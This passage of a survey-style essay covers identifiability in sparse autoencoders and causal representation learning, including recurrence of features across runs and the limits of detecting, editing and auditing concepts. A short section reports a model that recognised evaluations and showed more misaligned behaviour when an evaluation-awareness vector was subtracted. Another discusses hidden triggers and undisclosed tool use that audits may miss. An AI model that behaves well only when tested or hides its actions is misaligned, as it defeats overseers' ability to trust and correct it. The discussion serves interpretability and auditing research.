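The choice of pairs is just as important. Joshi and colleagues suggest that users could pair prompts at random. Random prompts can differ in almost any respect, so V would soon include nearly every concept, and its size could easily exceed the number of activations. The method needs pairs that keep most concepts fixed, and finding them requires some of the work that the method was meant to save.

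The new method was tested on the final layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. The table below compares its MCC scores with those of the best of four ordinary sparse autoencoders and those of linear probes trained on labels. The first four datasets consist of single words, and the others contain ordinary text.

| Dataset | Shift autoencoder | Best ordinary autoencoder | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
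| Language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Two concepts, both may change | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The gap for correlated concepts is the best evidence for the theory. The first two datasets each vary only one concept, so there are no other concepts to separate it from. On ordinary text the method still beats the other autoencoders, sometimes only slightly, but probes trained with labels do better on all four datasets.

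A direction from English to French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects. Ordinary autoencoders did no better than simple baselines on this test. However, the experiments depart from the theorem, because training limits the total size of the encoder's outputs instead of how many are nonzero, and the encoder has as many outputs as there are activations because nobody knows |V|. When Joshi and colleagues increased the number of outputs beyond |V|, MCC fell substantially while steering became more accurate. Good steering is therefore weak evidence that the method has separated the concepts.

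### Causal minimality in image generators

Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, make a stronger claim about generative models, that every concept can be recovered separately, up to an invertible function. Their principle of causal minimality is to choose the simplest causal model that explains the data. For images, the simplest model is the one with the fewest connections between concepts.

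The model arranges concepts in levels, from the text prompt down to the pixels. Unusually, the higher concepts are effects of the lower ones. Wheels, a frame and handlebars make a bicycle only in the right arrangement, so the concept "bicycle" selects those arrangements. The model can therefore explain why the parts depend on one another without connecting every pair.

The proof starts with the prompt as an auxiliary variable. Each part of the prompt identifies the block of top-level concepts that it influences, and intersecting these blocks isolates single concepts, as with paired views. The recovered concepts then serve as auxiliary variables for the next level down, so a failure near the top could affect everything below it. The proof applies the older condition for sparse connections to neighbouring levels, requiring that no lower concept have all the connections of another. If knights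 and horses always appear together, they remain one fused concept.

To apply the theory, Kong and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step. They used activations from an early, a middle and a late step, and connected the features with a causal discovery algorithm. In one picture of a cat, an early feature covered the whole face, a middle feature covered its centre, and late features covered the eyes and mouth.

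The link to the theorem is loose. A sparse autoencoder limits how many features are active in each image, while the theorem assumes a limit on how many connections each concept has. Stable Diffusion was also trained without either limit. Kong and colleagues describe their procedure as an approximation.

They found that switching off the strongest feature changed the picture far more at the early step than at the late one (0.220 against 0.002 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference). They interpret this as evidence of a hierarchy of concepts. But an early disturbance has many more steps in which to spread, so we would expect some difference even without a hierarchy.

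The features helped remove nudity from generated images. The table gives the rates from a nudity detector, in per cent, on four sets of prompts. The last column gives the lowest rate among the other methods.

| Prompts | Original model | Kong and colleagues | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 17.8 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Ring-A-Bell, average | 88.10 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| P4D | 98.70 | 0.66 | 1.99 |
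| UnlearnDiffAtk | 69.70 | 2.11 | 0.70 |

The paper claims the best result on every benchmark, but its figures show this for only two of the four. The method preserves the match between ordinary prompts and pictures well. These are good results for control, but they can't confirm that each feature is one true concept, because the true concepts are unknown.

### Which features recur when training is repeated

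With no true factors to compare against, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder several times and see which features recur. Paulo and Belrose changed only the random starting weights and kept the data and their order the same. They matched the features of two runs one to one and counted a pair as shared if its two encoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and its two decoder vectors did too.

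In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They compared only decoder vectors and called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs.

| Network | Features in each autoencoder | Share that recurred |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% shared by two runs |
| Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | 30% shared by two runs |
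| GPT-2 | 16,384 | 52% stable across runs |

About 10% of the GPT-2 features returned in at most 5% of the runs, and the remaining 38% were in between. The percentages in the table are not directly comparable because the criteria and networks differ. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap in larger autoencoders.

The cosine threshold of 0.7 is lenient for a claim about identifiability. It allows an angle of just over 45°, so a feature halfway between hue and elongation would count as a match for either. Two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are rarely that close, so a match is good evidence of similarity, but recovery up to scale requires a cosine of 1 or −1. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stricter thresholds leave fewer stable features.

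#### Why some features recur only as a group

Dictionary learning theory gives one reason for the difference between features. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes a classical condition based on the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the dictionary is known, its spark exceeds 2m, and each activation vector uses at most m directions, then each vector has only one such sparse code, because the difference between two codes would be a linear dependence among at most 2m directions. Recovering an unknown dictionary requires further structural assumptions.

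Gerasimov and colleagues built a small example in which this condition fails. Their artificial dictionary had 100 directions in 32 dimensions, with 80 directions unrestricted and the other 20 in a single plane. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 3, while each artificial activation vector combined eight directions. The autoencoders recovered the 80 unrestricted directions almost perfectly in every run. They recovered the other 20 only about a quarter of the time, although the learned features lay in a similar low-dimensional region across runs.

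This closely resembles partial identifiability, with some directions recovered individually and others only as a group. The unstable GPT-2 features show a similar pattern. They occupy a smaller part of the activation space than the stable features do. The main directions of that part in one run also fit the unstable features of other runs well.

That evidence calls for caution because the smaller part still has an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a typical vector's squared length. All the runs also use the same activations, so they may share a subspace because the data vary most there. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only one possible cause of instability, which may not explain every unstable feature.

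#### What recurrence can and cannot establish

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an autoencoder identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to give approximately the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. It treats identifiability as a prerequisite for recovering any true features. *Position* (2025) similarly connects agreement between runs to theorems that recover a dictionary up to order and scale.

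Recurrence is therefore some evidence of partial identifiability, but in practice neither its presence nor its absence is conclusive. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement they found to the many local optima of the training loss. If one run gets stuck in a worse solution, the best solution could still be unique. Two runs with equally good losses and different features would be better evidence that the data leave those features undetermined. More training doesn't remove the problem either. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%, even with ten billion training tokens.

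In a control using activations from a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features collapsed, although automatically generated explanations of the features could still score well. This makes the stable features found in trained networks more convincing, because it shows that sparse autoencoders don't produce recurring features regardless of the network. Checking for recurrence also revealed a failure that the explanation scores did not.

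The share of stable features depends on the type of autoencoder. A standard version, which penalises the total size of the feature values, had 81% stable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately than the version with 52%. A different penalty can therefore make more features stable without bringing them any closer to the variables the network uses.

Some conclusions about a network may hold even if its individual features aren't reproducible. *PhysSAE* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to networks that solve physical equations. Matched features from autoencoders trained with different seeds had a mean cosine similarity of only about 0.35, yet the measured localisation of causal effects stayed stable when the networks themselves were retrained with different seeds. Because the causal measurement was tested across network seeds rather than autoencoder seeds, repeating it with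 several autoencoders on one network would show more directly whether it depends on the choice of features.

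## Whether interpretability needs more than the chosen concepts

A complete inventory of what a network represents may be more than most users want. Rajendran and colleagues argue this about latent factors in general. Their reasoning runs through several parts of the paper, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Users ask about a few concepts. Someone interested in five concepts shouldn't have to recover a thousand factors.
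2. The true factors may be too many to recover, and they may mean nothing to people.
3. Nobody can manipulate some concepts, such as psychological traits, so the interventional data that full recovery usually requires don't exist for them.
4. A concept's evaluation map is enough to decide whether an observation satisfies the concept.

Conclusion: for many applications, users need only the evaluation maps of their chosen concepts and have no reason to reconstruct f and Z.

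The first two premises are plausible. Rajendran and colleagues point out that people keep inventing concepts. The concept of a mobile phone didn't exist a hundred years ago, so a fixed list of factors could hardly have included it. Moran and Aragam, who favour causal models, concede that principal component analysis, a classical method that finds the directions in which data vary most, gives well-defined factors that often have no clear interpretation. Even a familiar word like "size" could refer to physical size, file size or the size of a population. Someone therefore has to supply labels or other information about meaning in either case, and the weaker target only requires it earlier.

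The third premise is stronger for data about the world than for networks. A psychologist can't set a patient's personality to a chosen value, but a researcher can overwrite any activation in a network. Researchers therefore don't have to give up causal questions about networks for lack of interventions. Manipulating a single concept still isn't easy, because nobody knows beforehand which change to the activations alters that concept and nothing else.

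The fourth premise covers only detection. Users also want to edit concepts, explain behaviour and find problems that nobody anticipated. Evaluation maps are less useful for these tasks than for detection.

### Detecting a concept

A detector only has to separate the inputs a user wants from the rest. Suppose a user wants every picture whose warmth is above 2, and the learned value is 3 × (warmth + 1). A threshold of 9 selects exactly the same pictures. Any other increasing function of warmth would also work, with its own threshold. A few labelled pictures would help the user set the threshold and would show whether the learned value falls as warmth rises. The way the model represents elongation doesn't affect this detector.

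In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) also propose that the guarantee needed depends on the task. Binary classification, they propose, needs recovery only up to an affine map, steering needs recovery of the block containing the concept, and editing individual pieces of knowledge needs recovery of every factor separately. Detecting a single concept doesn't require even affine recovery, because any increasing function of the concept keeps the inputs in the same order.

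Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, provides a practical case. *Tim Hua's Shortform* recounts that Anthropic's researchers found, before the model's release, that it had become increasingly aware of evaluations. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the pragmatic approach to interpretability, reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8% when the researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness from its activations.

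The researchers could question the 0% by measuring how strongly the model represented being tested, without knowing everything else it represented. The 8% is harder to interpret because it came from an edit. The vector they subtracted may also have carried other concepts, such as caution, so the rate alone isn't enough to tell which concept had restrained the model. Subtracting unrelated vectors of the same length gives a useful comparison.

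Even a reliable detector may not measure what its name suggests. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found directions in the same model that correlate with 171 human emotion concepts. These directions track whichever emotion is relevant in the current context, and the same direction responds whether the situation is a fictional character's, the user's or the model's own. A high value for fear therefore doesn't show whose fear it is. A recovery theorem can't solve this problem, because the measurement may be correct even when its label is misleading.

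### Editing a concept

Two models can agree on the value of a concept in every picture and still disagree about how to change it. Let z₁ be hue and z₂ be lighting. Model A uses the coordinates (z₁, z₂). Model B uses

(z₁, z₂ + c·z₁),

and its mixing function subtracts c·z₁ from the second coordinate before it generates the picture. Both models produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. They also produce the same datasets after filtering for hue, because the filter depends only on z₁.

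Suppose a user makes an object redder by raising each model's first coordinate and holding its second fixed. The lighting stays the same in model A, but in model B it must change to keep the second coordinate fixed. The table shows this for c = 0.5.

| Picture | Hue | Lighting | Coordinates in model A | Coordinates in model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | (1, 2) | (1, 2.5) |
| Edited with model A | 3 | 2 | (3, 2) | (3, 3.5) |
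| Edited with model B | 3 | 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 2.5) |

Both edits give a hue of 3, so a hue detector can't show which is better, but the second edit also dims the lamp. In Shu and colleagues' terms, the evaluation map makes hue consistent, but a clean edit also requires restrictiveness, meaning that changing the hue changes nothing else.

Rajendran and colleagues' application to language models requires a clean edit, because it aims to change truthfulness "without affecting any other orthogonal concepts". But their definition of identifiability allows any invertible linear change of the latent coordinates, and such changes don't generally preserve right angles. In model B's coordinates, making an object redder under the same lamp means moving in the direction (1, 0.5), about 27° from model B's hue axis. A trained network has fixed coordinates, but even there, a right angle between two directions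 doesn't guarantee that the concepts are unrelated.

If a concept's value is ⟨a, v⟩ for activations v, a vector added to v has to satisfy only one equation to raise the concept by a given amount. In a layer with 4,096 activations, the vector can still vary in 4,095 dimensions.

#### What would settle the choice

Choosing between the two models requires information about what should stay fixed. Moran and Aragam review several kinds of data and assumptions that could provide it.

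The simplest are pairs of pictures that differ only in hue, which guarantee restrictiveness and so exclude model B.

Interventions are less straightforward. Suppose lighting doesn't influence hue, and an experimenter sets the hue without regard to any other factor. This doesn't exclude model B, because hue can be a cause of model B's second coordinate, and a change in hue alone then accounts for the new data. Setting the lighting in the same way does exclude model B, because lighting is then independent of hue, but the second coordinate still contains c·z₁. The experimenter may therefore have to intervene on the factors that should stay fixed, as well as on the one to edit. If there are many of them, the work approaches that of full recovery.

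Another assumption, called independent support, is that every combination of factor values can occur. If hue and lighting both range from 0 to 4, the true pairs of values fill a square. In model B, with c = 0.5, the second coordinate ranges from 0 to 4 when hue is 0 but from 2 to 6 when hue is 4, so the pairs fill a slanted parallelogram. Requiring the pairs to fill a rectangle excludes model B, even if hue and lighting are correlated. The assumption doesn't help if the factors have no upper or lower limits, because slanting an infinite plane gives the same plane. Rajendran and colleagues' theory assumes an unbounded latent space like this.

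Sometimes the user also has to decide which edit they want. Suppose the photographer chooses brighter lamps for redder objects. Repainting an object before the session would then change its hue and therefore the lighting, while recolouring it in the finished picture would change only its hue. Model A gives the result of recolouring, and a version of model B with a suitable negative c gives the result of repainting. To predict the result of repainting, the user must know that hue influences lighting.

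A less demanding solution is to add lighting to the chosen concepts, so that the user can require every edit to leave lighting unchanged. Each additional concept usually requires one more filtered dataset, and edits can still change factors left off the list, such as elongation.

The example also qualifies the proposal that steering needs only the concept's block. If the definition of block-identification applies to a single block, both models block-identify hue, but their edits differ. Recovering the block is enough for steering only if the factors outside it also stay separate from it, or if the user doesn't mind changing them.

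### Whether the network uses the concept

A concept can be present in a network's activations without affecting the output. Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ = hue and a₂ = lighting, and the output is 2a₂. A linear probe can read hue perfectly from this layer. If hue and lighting have a correlation of 0.8 in the training pictures, hue also has a correlation of 0.8 with the output. But changing a₁ doesn't change the output, which depends only on a₂.

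*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, warns that a probe may decode a property that later layers never use. It adds that a sufficiently flexible probe can be accurate by exploiting noise, even if the activations don't contain the information. One safeguard is a control task, which assigns random labels to words. If a probe learns those labels equally well, its success on the real task may come from memorising words.

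Probes can also find the wrong concept. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes for truth that failed on negated statements, even after training on the positive versions of those statements and on other negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann suspected that these probes had learned another feature correlated with truth in the training data. The paper replies that a successful probe still shows that the activations carry information correlated with the concept. How a system uses this information is a separate question. For example, neurons in the brain's primary visual cortex respond to patterns of light on the retina, but the brain processes their signals as information about objects.

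#### What causal tests add

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to form hypotheses, which researchers then test with interventions or other methods. These tests need more specialised data than probes do. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) attributes one such test to Elazar and colleagues. In it, researchers use a linear probe to find the directions that carry a concept, remove those directions, and measure how much the network's performance changes.

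In the small network above, removing a₁ leaves the output unchanged, which correctly suggests that the network doesn't use hue. But lighting still predicts 64% of the variance in hue, so a second probe would find hue again in a₂. Removing a₂ as well destroys the output, and someone could wrongly conclude that the network uses hue. The test is therefore easier to interpret when the concept isn't correlated with anything else the network uses.

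A lack of change can also mislead. If a network has two copies of a quantity and needs only one, removing either copy alone has no effect. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues describe a related problem, in which changing one set of components may be sufficient to alter a behaviour but not necessary, since other routes through the network may produce the same behaviour.

Changing a concept to see whether the output responds is itself an edit, so the result again depends on the choice between models A and B. With model B, raising hue by 2 lowers lighting by 1, and the output falls by 2 even though the network ignores hue. An evaluation map therefore can't generally establish whether a network uses a concept, even if researchers can set the activations freely, because they also have to know what to hold fixed. One exception is when the output depends on the concept alone, since all inputs with the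 same concept value then give the same output.

*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes how researchers manipulated language models' internal representations of beliefs. This consistently changed the models' performance on tests of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know or believe. The survey concludes that the models use these representations. The result is much better evidence of that than a probe's accuracy would be, although the manipulation may have changed other concepts too.

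Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusal, when a language model declines to answer a harmful request, to show which conclusions each kind of evidence supports. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer such a request anyway.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Some activations predict refusal | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
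| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| For one jailbroken prompt, a particular change would have caused refusal | The change would have worked on that run | The change would work on other prompts |

They also examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of them to mean more than the evidence supports. Many of these claims used verbs such as "encodes", which some readers interpret causally. The count measures ambiguous wording, so it doesn't show that half of the findings are wrong.

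### Concepts that nobody listed

An auditor who checks 20 chosen concepts may learn nothing about a twenty-first. The theorem for filtered data explicitly leaves everything outside the chosen concepts undetermined. Researchers could build a detector for evaluation awareness once they suspected that it mattered, but nobody will build a filter or detector for a concept that nobody suspects.

Joshi and colleagues raise a similar worry about a proposal to define interpretability through symmetries that people can understand. They warn of a streetlight effect, in which researchers search only where it is easy and miss structure that affects the model's behaviour. Some of that structure may not have a name yet. They compare the problem to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same. Researchers can detect the difference only if they have a suitable test, such as holding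 a magnet nearby.

An auditor can check whether a list of concepts is clearly incomplete. If the 20 concept values leave much of the variation in the model's output probabilities unexplained, something else must affect the output. But this check can easily miss rare triggers. If a hidden concept changes the model's behaviour on one input in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of including none of those inputs.

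One reply to the objection is that some partial results don't need a list of chosen concepts. Zheng and colleagues ask what users can recover without labels, and compare their answer to the classical way of defining a thing by what it shares with its kind and what sets it apart. Suppose an auditor records a model's written answers and its tool use on the same inputs. Using their set-based theory, the auditor would look for factors that affect both and factors that affect only one. A factor that affects the tool use but not the answers could be a sign that the model does something it doesn't mention.

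This is promising, but the theory's guarantee is weakest for the factors an auditor would most like to isolate, those that affect only the tools. Because of the gap in the theorem's second claim, shared factors may remain mixed into them. The theory also needs continuous observations, while a language model's words and tool calls are discrete. Even if a factor were recovered cleanly, it would not come with a label.

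The other reply is that nobody can recover all the concepts anyway, so the objection can't be that auditors should use a complete inventory instead. Even a complete inventory might consist of thousands of unnamed numbers that someone would still have to interpret.

This reply correctly shows that other methods share the problem, but it doesn't make a short list of concepts safe. Auditors can reduce the risk by using unsupervised methods to suggest concepts and filtered datasets to confirm them. Going from 20 concepts to 30 would usually raise the number of datasets from 22 to 32, which is feasible if each concept is easy to filter for. The unsupervised methods may still miss the concept that matters.

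### The case for causal models

Many researchers in causal representation learning think that causal structure is worth what it requires. Moran and Aragam question methods that explain a model after training, because the explanations may not reflect what the model computes. They cite proofs that many such methods do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour. They propose building models with interpretable latent variables from the start.

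They also expect causal models to transfer better to new conditions, because an intervention on one factor leaves the mechanisms behind the others unchanged. If a model has learned how the photographer chooses lamps for objects of different hues, it could reuse this knowledge when the objects change but the photographer doesn't. Moran and Aragam describe this advantage as widely believed, but they list the question of when causal representations improve transfer as an open problem. They also say that no general framework for estimating these models has emerged.

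Joshi and colleagues stress the value of guarantees, noting that edits to a model can fail when someone paraphrases the prompt and that probes can fail when the data change. With an identifiability theorem, researchers know which assumption to check and what failure to expect if it is false. Nanda and colleagues (2025) are more pragmatic and would judge methods by their success on well-chosen proxy tasks. Joshi and colleagues answer that such success is informative only if it rules out other internal explanations that would solve the proxy task but fail at the real goal.

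This is a good argument for guarantees, but it doesn't require recovering every factor. Rajendran and colleagues' theorem is also a guarantee, and Joshi and colleagues cite it among work that has begun to supply suitable assumptions. A pragmatist could also object that a guarantee is useful only if its assumptions can be checked, which Zheng and colleagues say is rarely possible in practice.

Some questions need causal structure. Li and colleagues mention that for problems such as counterfactual reasoning and controllable generation, causal theory can show when constraints on the latent space are useful or necessary. In their experiments on the CausalVerse benchmark, however, the effect of such constraints depended strongly on the training task used with them. Safety researchers may want to know whether an output would have been harmful without a certain intervention. To answer, they must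 specify what would have stayed the same, and Joshi and colleagues call such counterfactual guarantees exceptionally difficult to obtain.

#### When correct measurements give the wrong effect

Even perfect evaluation maps can lead to a wrong estimate of an effect. In an example from Moran and Aragam, z₁ influences z₂, and

z₃ = −3z₁ + 3z₂ + noise
z₄ = z₃ + noise.

Setting z₂ one unit higher therefore raises z₄ by 3 on average. Suppose z₂ = z₁ + noise, where z₁ and the noise are independent and each have variance 1. A user who measures only z₂ and z₄ will find that z₄ rises by just 1.5 for each unit of z₂, because inputs with a high z₂ also tend to have a high z₁, which lowers z₄.

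The user can correct this without recovering every factor. Comparing inputs with the same z₁ gives the right answer, 3. But comparing inputs with the same z₃ gives 0, because z₂ affects z₄ only through z₃. Which variable the user should hold fixed depends on the causal graph, which the evaluation maps don't provide.

Yao and colleagues examine how accurately each variable in such a calculation must be recovered. For a variable that the user only holds fixed, like z₁, any invertible function of it is enough, because fixing the function's value also fixes z₁. Several such variables can even remain mixed within a block. But if the cause or the outcome is latent, block recovery isn't enough to estimate an average effect.

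An unknown nonlinear scale can even reverse the sign of the effect. Suppose a new lamp changes the warmth of two pictures, and the recovered value is the cube of warmth:

| Picture | Warmth before | Warmth after | Change in warmth | Change in recovered value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 2 | +2 | +8 |
| Second | 3 | 2 | −1 | −19 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2 | +0.5 | −5.5 |

The lamp makes the pictures warmer on average, but the recovered values suggest the opposite. The theorem for filtered data avoids this problem because it guarantees recovery of warmth up to scale and shift. The user then needs only a few labelled pictures to determine the sign and unit of the effect.
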